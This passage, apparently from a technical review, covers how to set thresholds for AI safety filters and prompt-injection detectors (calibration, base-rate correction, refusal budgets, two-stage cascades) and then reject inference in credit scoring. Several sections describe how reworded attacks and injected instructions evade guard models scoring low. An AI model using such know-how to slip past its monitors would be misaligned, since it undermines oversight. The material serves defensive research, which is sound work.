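$$p\,c_{FN} > (1-p)\,c_{FP} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

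*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the threshold in this form and credits the reasoning to Elkan. The threshold depends only on how many times worse a missed harm is than a wrong refusal. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%, and the developer should block some requests that are almost certainly innocent.

The costs can also differ from case to case. In another of Elkan's examples, a bank that refuses a card payment gains $20 if the payment was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was legitimate. A bank that approves the payment loses the whole amount if it was fraudulent and earns 2% of it if it was legitimate. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 40%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds 3.8%. By the same logic, a filter that scores topics separately should have a much lower threshold for nerve agents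 than for insults.

### Why a raw score of 0.99 can mean 1%

The rule needs a probability, and *To do or not to do* (2021) notes that scores that only rank cases correctly aren't enough. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) shows that if a developer passes everything scoring below a threshold and the scores are calibrated, the share of harmful cases among those passed can't exceed the threshold. If the scores of the passed cases are too low on average, the share of harmful cases exceeds their average score by exactly that shortfall.

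Filters are likely to be miscalibrated because of how developers train them. Half of the training prompts in Cunningham and Peng's work on Anthropic's filters were harmful. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) trained their filter, LLaDA-Guard, on 40,000 examples, half of them unsafe. At best, such a filter learns how likely a request is to be harmful when half of all requests are.

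Elkan proved how to convert a probability that is correct at one base rate, $b$, into one that is correct at another, $b'$. The result is simplest in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{b'}{1-b'} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b}$$

If half the training data is harmful, the last term is zero. At the assumed base rate of 1 in 10,000, the middle term is ln(1/9,999), or −9.21. Adding it to the log-odds of a 0.99 score lowers them from 4.60 to −4.61, a probability of about 1%. In a loan portfolio with 5% defaulters, the log-odds fall by only 2.94.

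| Score after training on half bad cases | Probability if 1 in 10,000 is bad | Probability if 5% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.09% | 32% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 84% |
| 0.999 | 9% | 98% |
| 0.9999 | 50% | 99.8% |

Lenders know this problem well because they often build scorecards on equal numbers of good and bad accounts. The handbook *Credit Risk Scorecards* covers two adjustments for it, an offset and sampling weights. A lender who forgot to adjust would notice when far fewer customers defaulted than predicted.

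An uncorrected threshold of 0.5, which Lek and colleagues use in their tests, would block every exchange with a probability of harm above 0.01% in the imaginary service. That is right only if a missed harm is 9,999 times as bad as a wrong refusal, which is also the weight KS gives it. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) picks the KS threshold for its filters, under the name Youden index, and calls it optimal. It also tries a "pessimistic" threshold, set at the lowest score of any known harmful example. This catches every known harmful example in the data at hand, but a single mislabelled example could lower the threshold enough to block most traffic.

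The correction also requires a base rate, and no developer has published one. If harm is ten times as common as assumed, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a 9% probability of harm. If harm is ten times rarer, the probability is 0.1%. Changing the base rate doesn't change the order of the scores, so a wrong guess matters only when the developer compares the probability with a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is.

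### The assumption behind the correction

Elkan's proof assumes that only the base rate changes, so harmful and harmless cases must each look the way they did in training. The harmless cases may look different from the first day of use, because a filter against bioweapons was probably trained on many harmless questions about biology, but the traffic it screens is full of recipes and computer code.

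Attackers' adaptation breaks the first condition. Suppose that 5% of harmful training examples and 90% of harmless ones scored below 0.1. In the imaginary service, about 90 million exchanges would score below 0.1, and 500 of them would be harmful, or 5.6 in a million. If attackers learn to reword their requests so that 60% of harmful exchanges score below 0.1, that range will contain 6,000 harmful exchanges out of about 90 million, and the true probability will be twelve times higher. The base rate hasn't changed, so the correction stays at −9.21 and every corrected score in that range is far too low. The developer would need fresh examples of the new attacks to make the scores accurate again.

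### How well calibrated are published filters?

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by confidence, then average the gap between the filter's confidence and the share of verdicts it got right:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine openly available filters on 12 benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on answers, at 11.4%. Most of the filters examined in detail gave the bulk of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence.

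The averages hide large differences between kinds of content. WildGuard's error was 4.4% on a set of plainly dangerous requests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation data. The original Llama Guard's error was 9.0% on OpenAI's data and 68.1% on HarmBench. Its error also depended on which model wrote the answers it judged. Under jailbreak attacks, it was 10.5% for answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% for answers from Solar.

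On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. That F1 means at most about 13% of its verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can explain only about 13 points of the calibration error. The rest must come from correct verdicts that WildGuard gave with low confidence. Attacks can apparently make a filter either overconfident or underconfident, which makes it hard to correct the scores with a single adjustment.

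Liu and colleagues tried such adjustments, including temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by one number to soften or sharpen the probabilities without changing any verdict. They chose the number on one small benchmark and applied it to the others, and WildGuard's average error on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%. Another method, which measures a filter's bias on a blank input and corrects for it, helped several filters but raised WildGuard's error to 24.1%.

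Lek and colleagues compared 13 filters on seven benchmarks. Average ECE ranged from 8.75% for their own LLaDA-Guard to 25.8% for a small Granite Guardian model. The largest Qwen3Guard model ranked prompts and answers best, but its ECE averaged 13.8%, with 3.2% on one benchmark and 26.9% on another. For WildGuard on OpenAI's moderation data, they measured an ECE of 20.6%, while Liu and colleagues found 33.8%. The set-ups probably differed in some detail, so a developer shouldn't expect a published calibration figure to hold on its own service.

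LLaDA-Guard estimates how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text, and its score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two. The practical advantage is that a developer can add the log-odds of the real base rate directly to that score, though the result is only as accurate as those estimates.

Filters that reason before they answer may be worse suited to threshold setting. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a filter that outputs only a label had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.5%. A reasoning filter had 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. This left no useful place for a strict threshold, and at a false positive rate of 1% the filter kept only about a tenth of its recall.

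*CorrectGuard* (2026) trains separate models to predict whether a filter's verdict is right. On data sets not used in training, these models still ranked verdicts well, but the lowest calibration error was 20.6 points. A change of data seems to harm calibration much more than ranking, so a filter can keep a good Gini while its probabilities become too inaccurate to use.

When harm is rare, a filter can have a low ECE and still score attacks badly. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on 60 documents with harmful injected instructions and 778 harmless ones. Its ECE was 0.062, which would pass an ordinary audit, but on the attacks alone the scores fell short of 1 by an average of 0.907. Biswas argues that the harmless majority hides this failure in the overall figure. This is clearly right, because a detector that scored every document zero would have an ECE of 0.072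 on this test and 0.0001 in the imaginary service.

The attack-only figure exaggerates in the other direction. A detector that gave every document a probability of 7.2%, the share of attacks in the test, would be perfectly calibrated but useless, and it would still score 0.928 on this measure. The figure mainly shows that the detector couldn't recognize the attacks with any confidence.

ECE is also too coarse for the scores that matter. Raw scores of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by less than one percentage point, but if 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful, they correspond to a 1% and a 9% probability of harm. A filter with an ECE of 1.5% could easily have raw scores that are off by that one point. A better check is to have reviewers label a random sample of real exchanges from each band of high scores. The share labeled harmful estimates the probability for that band, with no correction for base rate.

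### Setting the threshold by a budget of wrong refusals

Even with calibrated probabilities, a developer would still need the cost ratio to set a threshold, and the result depends heavily on that ratio. The table applies the cost rule to Filter A, the imaginary filter whose scores average 0 for harmless exchanges and 3 for harmful ones.

| How many times worse a missed harm is than a wrong refusal | Threshold probability | Harmless exchanges refused | Harmful exchanges missed |
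|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 120,000 | 5,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.2 million | 2,300 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 6.7 million | 670 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 51 million | 12 |

People might agree on a ratio to within a factor of ten for insults or spam, but they won't for catastrophic harm. The expected harm from one missed exchange is the damage an attack would do multiplied by the chance that this particular answer determines whether the attack happens, and nobody has data on that chance. Two sensible people could differ by a factor of a thousand, which in the table separates a filter that annoys some users from one that shuts down half the service.

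So developers often start instead by deciding how many harmless requests they are willing to refuse, as Anthropic's researchers did with their 0.1% limit. *Gate AI* (2026) picks the threshold with the highest F1 score among those with a false positive rate of at most 1%. It calls the 1% limit a deployment choice and justifies it as roughly the rate above which users start to ignore or bypass a detector.

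A budget has real advantages. A developer can measure the refusal rate on ordinary traffic within hours, without a base rate or calibrated probabilities.

But every budget implies a judgment about how much worse a missed harm is than a wrong refusal, even if nobody states it. If Filter A refuses 0.05% of harmless exchanges, its threshold is right only if a missed harm is about 46 times as bad as a wrong refusal. For Filter B, whose harmful scores are more spread out, the same budget implies a ratio of about 95. Few people would say that helping someone with a nerve agent is only 46 or 95 times as bad as a wrong refusal. They might still defend the budget because the filter is only one of several safeguards, but the developer should have to make that separate argument.

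Kramár and colleagues come closer to stating how bad each kind of error is. They choose the threshold for their Gemini probe by minimizing a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic and 5 on missed attacks. The weights apply to rates, as they do in KS, so in the imaginary service one missed harm would count as much as 1,000 wrong refusals, even though the weight on false alarms is ten times the weight on missed attacks.

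An earlier version of their work gave missed attacks a weight of 1, equivalent to 200 wrong refusals. With that weight, the probe they selected for most of their experiments wrongly flagged 0.21% of ordinary prompts and missed 16.7% of short attacks. With a weight of 5, it wrongly flagged 0.7% and missed 8.6%. They changed the weight because the earlier setting missed too many attacks.

The actual refusal rate can also drift from the budget, as it did for Anthropic's filters in production. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set thresholds on training images for a false positive rate of 5% and got about 6% on test images. In its experiments, improving the probabilities didn't keep the rate on target. Biswas set three detectors to a rate of 1% on ordinary prompts, and they flagged 2.7%, 14.5% and 39.7% of harmless emails and tables.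 A developer can at least see this drift in its own traffic and move the threshold.

The refusal budget does not limit missed harm, which is also harder to see. With thresholds fixed in the same way, Biswas's detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the type. A general-purpose language model used as a fourth detector separated attacks from harmless documents well, with an AUC of 0.909 for instructions that hijack a model's task. But it missed 80.5% of these attacks because its threshold had been set on ordinary prompts and was too high for documents. It flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, so anyone monitoring only the refusal budget would have concluded that it was working well.

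A developer can set a limit on missed harm instead. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes methods that use labeled examples to find a threshold that keeps the expected loss below a chosen level, either on average or with high probability. The high-probability version gives a stronger guarantee but needs a stricter threshold and usually more examples. These guarantees cover only future cases that resemble the examples, so they have the same weakness against new attacks as the base-rate correction.

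The limit should apply to the share of harmful exchanges that get through. If the rule were instead that at most 1% of passed exchanges may be harmful, the imaginary service could block nothing and still have only a hundredth of the harmful share allowed.

For severe harms, a refusal budget is probably the more workable starting point, provided that the developer also reports the estimated misses and the implied cost ratio. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) recommends judging classifiers across a range of thresholds and base rates. This helps when people cannot agree on the costs, because each person can look up the result for their own cost ratio.

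### Two thresholds for a two-stage filter

Much of the trade-off between wrongful refusals and misses arises because the filter can only pass or block an exchange. A two-stage filter adds a third option, further review. A first model that needs little compute scores every exchange, passes those with low scores, blocks those with very high scores, and sends the rest to a model that needs more compute or to a human reviewer.

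The cost rule extends to this case. Let $r$ be the cost of a second look, and suppose for simplicity that the second look is always right. It is worth paying for when $r$ is smaller than both the expected cost of passing and the expected cost of blocking:

$$\frac{r}{c_{FN}} < p < 1 - \frac{r}{c_{FP}}$$

Suppose a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and a second look is a tenth as bad as a wrong refusal. The filter should then send an exchange for a second look when the probability of harm is above 0.1%, and block it outright above 90%. Without the option of a second look, it would block above 1%. If the first model was trained on data that was half harmful, the 0.1% and 90% thresholds correspond to raw scores of 0.91 and 0.99999, so it would hardly ever block anything on its own and would mainly select exchanges for a second look.

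Kramár and colleagues built such a cascade from their probe and a Gemini model. They first tried a band centred on a single threshold, then let its upper and lower thresholds vary independently, because false positives and false negatives are not equally serious. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide.

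The base rate is higher for the second model. If the first stage forwards 5% of traffic and 90% of the harmful exchanges, about 1 in 560 of the forwarded exchanges is harmful, and the correction for the second model shrinks from −9.21 to −6.32. This correction is still only approximate, because the harmless exchanges that reach the second model are the ones that look suspicious, and they won't resemble the harmless half of its training data.

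Poor calibration can eliminate the savings from a filter that decides the cases it is confident about and defers the rest. *UniGuard* (2026) tested such a filter. Without a training step to calibrate its confidence, the filter deferred most cases. It did well on the few it decided, but those were easy.

The lower threshold is riskier because the second model never checks anything that scores below it. The attacks that Biswas's detectors missed had average scores between about 0.001 and 0.007. A cascade that forwards only uncertain cases would have let them through, however good its second model was.

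## Does reject inference work in lending?

To check how well a score predicts repayment, a lender needs to know the outcomes for applicants above and below the cut-off. It learns how accepted applicants repaid, but not how rejected ones would have. Reject inference estimates those missing outcomes, usually so that the lender can build its next scorecard on all applicants. A safety filter, by contrast, is missing labels mostly for the exchanges it lets through.

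Reject inference sometimes helps a little. In the few tests where researchers knew whether applicants who would normally be rejected repaid their loans, most methods hardly improved the scorecard and several made it worse. Lenders seem to gain more by correcting their estimates of how well a scorecard performs, or by accepting a random few of the applicants they would normally reject and seeing who repays.

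### Missing at random and missing not at random

How much the gap matters depends on why the bank turned people down. Suppose it follows a scorecard exactly and keeps every characteristic that the scorecard uses. Two applicants with the same recorded characteristics then get the same decision, however they would have repaid. Statisticians call such outcomes missing at random (MAR), a confusing name because the decisions themselves are far from random. With $x$ for the recorded characteristics and $y$ for the repayment outcome:

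$$P(\text{accepted}\mid x, y) = P(\text{accepted}\mid x)$$

Outcomes are missing not at random (MNAR) when the lending decision depended partly on something that affects repayment but isn't in the data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of staff who reject an applicant the scorecard had passed because of a court judgment for debt. If the bank's data leave out the judgment, rejected applicants are worse risks than accepted applicants with the same recorded data.

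Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring* that a bank can't test whether repayment outcomes are missing at random (MAR) or not, because the test would need the outcomes of rejected applicants. Under MAR, a logistic regression fitted only to accepted applicants is unbiased, provided that the same equation holds for everyone. Many reject inference methods also assume MAR, so they may be correcting a model that doesn't need correction.

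Reject inference can help when the regression equation has the wrong shape. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, describe a case where risk follows a straight line among accepted applicants but curves among the less reliable ones. If outcomes are missing not at random (MNAR), the regression is biased, and a method that assumes they are missing at random (MAR) doesn't remove the bias.

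### How the main methods work

Augmentation, or reweighting, makes some accepted applicants count for more. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) tests a version in which the bank first fits a model of its own past decisions and sorts all applicants into bands by their estimated chance of acceptance. In a band with $A$ accepted and $R$ rejected applicants, each accepted applicant gets a weight of $(A+R)/A$. With 100 accepted and 300 rejected, each accepted applicant counts as four. The bank then fits the scorecard to the weighted data. This method assumes that accepted and rejected applicants in the same band would repay at the same rate.

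Parcelling instead gives each rejected applicant an outcome. The bank builds a scorecard on accepted applicants, scores everyone with it, and notes the bad rate among accepted applicants in each score band. Rejected applicants are probably riskier, so the bank multiplies that rate by a chosen factor. It then labels the resulting share of the band's rejected applicants as bad, picking them at random. The invented figures below use a factor of 2.

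| Score band | Accepted | Bad among accepted | Rejected | Assumed bad rate of rejected | Rejected labelled bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 100 | 4% | 4 |
| Medium risk | 600 | 48 (8%) | 400 | 16% | 64 |
| High risk | 200 | 40 (20%) | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| Total | 1,800 | 108 (6%) | 1,500 | 31% | 468 |

The bank labels the other 1,032 rejected applicants good and builds the new scorecard on all 3,300 people, of whom 17.5% now count as bad. With a factor of 1 that share would be 10.4%, and with a factor of 3 it would be 24.5%. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) tried all three factors in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*. Nothing in the bank's data shows which factor is right, so parcelling can handle MNAR only if the analyst guesses it correctly.

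Fuzzy augmentation avoids the random draw. A rejected applicant with an estimated default probability of 40% enters the data twice, as a bad case with a weight of 0.4 and as a good case with a weight of 0.6. This assumes that the estimated probabilities are right for rejected applicants. But if they come unchanged from a logistic regression, and the bank refits the same regression, the scorecard stays exactly as it was. With $y_i = 1$ for a bad case and $p_i$ for its estimated probability, the regression chooses coefficients for which

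$$\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,x_i = 0$$

Each rejected applicant adds $p(1-p)x - (1-p)px = 0$ to this sum, so the old coefficients still solve the equation. To change the scorecard, the analyst has to raise the probabilities or bring in a different model. The data set looks larger, so the reported standard errors shrink even though the bank has learned nothing. Crook and Banasik warn of the same false precision when a bank labels rejected applicants by applying a cut-off to their scores.

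Self-learning begins with a model trained on accepted applicants and uses it to label only the rejected applicants with the most extreme scores. The bank adds the newly labeled applicants to the training data, refits the model and repeats the process until no extreme scores remain. Accepted and rejected applicants come from different distributions because the bank's own scorecard separated them, but the standard version of self-learning assumes they come from the same one. An early labeling mistake also affects every later round.

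In 2019 Kozodoi and colleagues modified the procedure to limit such mistakes. They dropped the rejected applicants who were most and least similar to accepted ones, then labeled the rest with a simple logistic regression and saved a more flexible model for the final score. Their version could also label more applicants bad than good.

Heckman-type selection models are the main option designed for MNAR. They estimate two equations together, one for default and one for acceptance:

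$$\text{tendency to default} = f_1(x_1) + \varepsilon_1, \qquad \text{tendency to be accepted} = f_2(x_2) + \varepsilon_2$$

If applicants who got loans for reasons outside the acceptance equation also default less often than the default equation predicts, then $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are correlated, and the model adjusts the default equation for that correlation. The usual version assumes that both error terms are normally distributed. In practice it also relies on variables that appear only in the acceptance equation.

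Banasik and Crook work through the possible cases and find only one in which using two equations, one for the bank's decision and one for default, improves on a single equation. In that case, the bank's decisions depended on information that also affects default but is missing from both equations, such as the reason for an override. If the bank followed its rule exactly, the error term in the decision equation, $\varepsilon_2$, is zero, so it cannot be correlated with the error term in the default equation.

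### Tests on people the bank would have rejected

Hand and Henley asked in the title of a 1993 article whether reject inference can ever work. Crook and Banasik explain that Hand and Henley objected to reweighting because variables that shaped the old decisions can be missing from the new scorecard. Suppose the old scorecard used court judgments and the new one doesn't. Among applicants who look alike on the new characteristics, the rejected ones will have more judgments and will repay less often. Giving the accepted applicants larger weights therefore can't make them represent the rejected ones.

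Crook and Banasik had rare data for testing reject inference. For a period in 1997, a lender accepted almost every applicant and recorded which ones it would normally have rejected. A logistic regression built on the normally accepted applicants had an AUC of 0.7818 across all applicants, and one built on everybody had 0.7837. So even perfect knowledge of the rejected applicants raised the AUC by only 0.002. Reweighting lowered the first model's AUC to 0.7765.

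This lender normally accepted about two-thirds of applicants, and nearly 30% of those turned out bad, so its data covered many poor risks. In 2007 Banasik and Crook therefore simulated a stricter lender. They built an acceptance model on Scottish applicants, used it to rank 9,668 English and Welsh applicants, and treated only the top fifth as accepted.

A scorecard built on that fifth classified 70.2% of all applicants correctly, compared with 73.7% for one built on everybody, so there was now room for improvement. Reweighting lowered the figure to 69.2%. A model with a Heckman-type correction got 69.8%, slightly worse than the same kind of model without the correction. Knowing the overall share of bad applicants did help. Moving the cut-off to match that share raised the figure from 70.2% to 72.6%, about two-thirds of the possible gain, without any change to the scorecard.

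Reweighting failed because it gave enormous weight to very few people. Among the 1,289 accepted applicants in the training data, 167 had characteristics that the acceptance model associated with rejection, and these were weighted to represent all 5,157 rejected applicants. The 37 with the lowest estimated chance of acceptance represented 4,641 people. Only six of the 37 (16%) were bad, compared with 39% of the rejected applicants.

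The newer test in Kozodoi and colleagues' 2024 study uses data from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, and 66% of these borrowers missed at least three months of payments, compared with 39% of borrowers it had accepted in the usual way. The researchers trained scorecards with each method and tested them on the random sample. The last column gives the bad rate among the applicants each scorecard would accept, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

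| Method | AUC | Bad rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all rejected applicants bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Heckman-type model, bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Heckman-type model, two-step | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Bias-aware self-learning, which extends the 2019 procedure, avoids about 18 bad loans in every 1,000. That is a useful gain, but Kozodoi and colleagues call the potential of reject inference modest. They also designed the winning method, and the lender's default rate is unusually high.

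In their simulations, the method recovered about a quarter of the loss caused by the missing repayments. It helped when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants, in a population where only 30% were good. The Heckman-type model beat it only when staff overrode more than a fifth of the scorecard's decisions.

Reweighting did better here than in the British tests, perhaps because the final scorecards were tree-based models with over 2,000 characteristics. Ehrhardt and colleagues note that the argument for leaving a logistic regression uncorrected under MAR doesn't apply to such models. They compared methods on simulated data and on loans from Crédit Agricole, and no method was best throughout.

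### Correcting the evaluation instead

Missing repayment data also distort the figures that a bank uses to judge its scorecards. Crook and Banasik's model had an AUC of 0.793 on accepted applicants and 0.782 on all applicants. In the 2019 study of the microloans, the AUC was instead lower on accepted applicants, at 0.730, than on the random sample, at 0.801. A bank therefore can't assume that testing on accepted applicants always overstates a scorecard's performance, or correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

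A team also can't rely on tests on accepted applicants to rank its candidate models. The 2019 study compared 28 versions of self-learning by their AUC. The rank correlation between the results on accepted applicants and on the random sample was −0.0009, so choosing a version by its results on accepted applicants, as teams usually do, was about as good as choosing at random.

Kozodoi and colleagues proposed a substitute called kickout, which compares the applicants a model would accept before and after reject inference. A method scores higher for dropping known bad borrowers and lower for dropping known good ones. Kickout had a correlation of 0.41 with results on the random sample, which makes it an imperfect but useful substitute.

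Their 2024 method, Bayesian evaluation, brings rejected applicants into the test:

1. Take each rejected applicant's default probability from an earlier scorecard.
2. Draw an outcome at random with that probability.
3. Calculate the AUC, or any other measure, on accepted and rejected applicants together.
4. Repeat the draw and average the results until the average settles.

On the Monedo data, this reduced the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 to 0.011, and in the estimated bad rate among accepted applicants from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. The invented outcomes still depend on an old and possibly biased scorecard, but in simulations, using even badly corrupted scores gave better estimates than leaving out the rejected applicants. Such errors probably matter less for evaluation than for training, because evaluation needs only roughly the right number of bad applicants at each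 score, while training a better scorecard requires knowing which characteristics distinguish bad applicants from good ones.

Profits follow the same pattern. For an average loan of $375, and assuming a default costs the lender half of what the borrower owes, bias-aware self-learning added $2.97 of profit per loan. Bayesian evaluation added $29.27 when the lender used it to choose how many applicants to accept. The larger gain depends on the lender being able to set its acceptance rate anywhere from 10% to 50%, so a bank with a fixed lending target would gain less.

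### Why many lenders still use the methods

Reject inference is still common in lending, and the FDIC describes the usual sample for a new scorecard as including rejected applicants. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, some specialists attribute any benefit to chance alone, while others defend the methods as good practice with moderate gains.

Some studies support reject inference. *Driving Financial Inclusion Through Advanced Scoring with Alternative Data* (2025) reports that parcelling was crucial to a scorecard for subprime borrowers that outperformed credit bureau scores. Chen and Åstebro (2012), in *Bound and Collapse Bayesian Reject Inference for Credit Scoring*, report better classification on real data when outcomes are missing not at random (MNAR).

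*Reject inference in application scorecards* (Nguyen, 2016) finds that ignoring rejected applications significantly affects a scorecard's accuracy. Nguyen also takes the sharp fall in standard errors as evidence that the population is better represented, but this evidence is weak because inferred outcomes shrink standard errors whether or not they are right. Gains in accuracy are harder to assess. Ehrhardt and colleagues warn that any performance figure calculated on inferred outcomes is deceptive, and few lenders have a random sample to use instead.

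Some practitioners value the methods for other reasons. Experian's *Reject Inference and Underwriting* says the methods may help lenders find good customers they had overlooked. Wiserfunding's *Solving sample selection bias in credit scoring* argues that accuracy shouldn't be the main goal. It says that including rejected applicants brings a new model closer to the judgment of the bank's underwriters, who will then understand it better and override it less often. That is a sensible aim for a bank about to automate its decisions, but a model built to agree with underwriters will also repeat their mistakes.

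Reject inference is more likely to work when the lender has learned something new since the rejection. Crook and Banasik describe a study of business leases by Ash and Meester, who used credit bureau data on how rejected applicants had repaid other lenders. Ash and Meester's estimates of the share of bad cases were considerably closer to the actual share than those of a model built on accepted applicants alone.

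*Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fraud detection system that uses newer scores in a similar way. A language model writes the reward for a program that blocks online payments. The reward covers approved payments with known outcomes and payments that older models blocked, which the newest fraud scores help to judge. Over four months, the system's precision, weighted by payment value, averaged 3.4 points higher than that of a version trained only on approved payments. The paper cautions against treating the inferred outcomes as true labels, since an old block may have depended on information that the newest models lack.

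### Can another characteristic reveal what rejections hide?

Statisticians can also deal with MNAR by looking for a shadow variable. This is a characteristic that predicts default but makes no difference to acceptance among applicants who match on repayment and everything else.

Suppose that time at the current address is such a characteristic. Among accepted applicants, 20% of good payers and 60% of bad payers moved recently, and because the bank ignored this, the same shares hold among rejected ones. If 32% of all applicants moved recently, the bank can calculate the share of bad payers among all applicants, $q$, without lending to the rejected ones. It solves $0.2(1-q) + 0.6q = 0.32$, which gives a $q$ of 30%.

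The method needs a strong link between the characteristic and default. If the two shares were 20% and 21%, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the 32% figure would move the estimate of $q$ by 10 points.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) shows how badly the shadow-variable method can fail with real data. A German bank had received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. A 2013 study by Bücker and others used months at the current address as the shadow variable because, of the bank's 13 characteristics, it had the least effect on acceptance. Bücker reproduced that study's results almost to the last decimal, then tested whether the variable predicted default. It scored 0.33, while Bücker's standard for a usable variable is 10.

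The 2013 estimate implied that a good payer's odds of acceptance were 939 times those of a bad payer with the same characteristics. Bücker's 95% range runs from 1.6 to about 630,000, and it is approximate because the method doesn't guarantee 95% coverage. The data therefore fit both a bank that could barely recognize bad payers and one that almost never missed them.

None of the other characteristics would have worked. Four passed the test of having no detectable influence of their own on acceptance, but the best of them scored only 3.0 for predicting default. Only the credit bureau score exceeded 10, but it was among the three strongest influences on acceptance.

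Reweighting did not solve the problem either. The bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, so one accepted applicant could have a weight of up to 307.

Bücker repeated the check on 1,839,397 applications made in 2014 to Lending Club, an American company that published data on declined applications as well as funded ones. The company funded 223,102 of them, and 41,161 of those borrowers defaulted. All six available characteristics influenced acceptance. The credit score was the best predictor of default, but it affected acceptance about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment.

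Bücker proves that this should be expected. Suppose a lender's decisions depend on applicants' characteristics only through a score, and the score is the best predictor of default among all models of some type, such as linear ones. Any characteristic the score uses affects the chance of acceptance, so it can't be a shadow variable. A characteristic the score leaves out couldn't have improved the prediction, at least within that type of model. So if a lender uses its data well, a statistician won't later find a useful characteristic that the score left out.

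The proposition has three exceptions:

- A characteristic may matter in a way that the scorecard can't represent. If both very short and very long employment signal risk, a linear scorecard can miss the pattern entirely.
- The statistician may want to predict something else, such as default over a longer period than the scorecard covers.
- The lender may have built the score on a different population, for instance on its own previously accepted customers.

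Manual overrides don't create another exception, because they give characteristics more ways to influence the decision. In Bücker's simulations, a characteristic was no more usable when the scorecard captured half of its effect than when it captured all of it. It became usable only when the scorecard captured none of the relevant part.

The proof doesn't establish why the two real data sets looked as they did. Bücker acknowledges that even a valid shadow variable can appear to influence acceptance when acceptance depends strongly on repayment. Either way, the practical advice is still to look for patterns that the scorecard could not use.

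Bücker also tried assuming a limit on the hidden selection, using the bank's 5,908 applications from existing customers. If a good payer was at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad payer with the same characteristics, the direction of only one of nine previously significant effects remained certain at the 95% level: applicants in the worst credit bureau class were still worse risks. This approach doesn't need a shadow variable, but it establishes too little to rebuild a whole scorecard.

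### Retraining and random approvals

A lender that rebuilds its scorecard every few years trains each version on people whom earlier versions accepted. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) describes how this can permanently keep a group, such as applicants without a credit history, out of the data. The model rejects them, so the lender never collects the repayment records that might have corrected the model.

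Reject inference can hide this problem instead of solving it. In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) study lenders that repeatedly retrain their models. According to Bücker's summary, they find that reject inference can raise accuracy from one cycle to the next while recall collapses. Accuracy can be high while recall is low whenever one outcome is much more common than the other. If 95% of the borrowers in the data repay, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is 95% accurate but identifies no defaulters.

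Scarone and Baeza-Yates break the loop by having the lender deliberately approve a fraction of the applicants it would otherwise reject. In their experiments, with two machine-learning methods and three real data sets, accuracy was highest when the lender approved none of these applicants, but the quality of the rejections improved when it approved some. Approving 2% to 5% was enough to show how serious the problem was, at almost no cost.

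Random approval has an advantage over every method above because the lender knows the chance of acceptance instead of estimating it. If the lender approves 3% of rejected applicants at random, each one approved represents about 33 rejected applicants, and it doesn't need to assume anything about hidden information. It can use the same sample for training, for evaluation, and to test whether reject inference works on its own customers.

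The cost of approving some applicants who would otherwise be rejected depends on the product. If a lender approves 3% of 10,000 such applicants, it makes 300 extra loans. If 39% of these go bad, as among the rejected applicants in Banasik and Crook's simulation, the lender takes on 117 bad loans and learns the bad rate of its rejected applicants to within about 5.5 percentage points. That may be cheap for a company lending $375 at a time, but probably not for a mortgage lender, and Kozodoi and colleagues describe such samples as very costly.

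The choice of which rejected applicants to finance also has to be random. Ehrhardt and colleagues note that staff sometimes override a rejection because they have evidence that the applicant is a good risk. Those applicants' repayments would make the rejected group look safer than it is.

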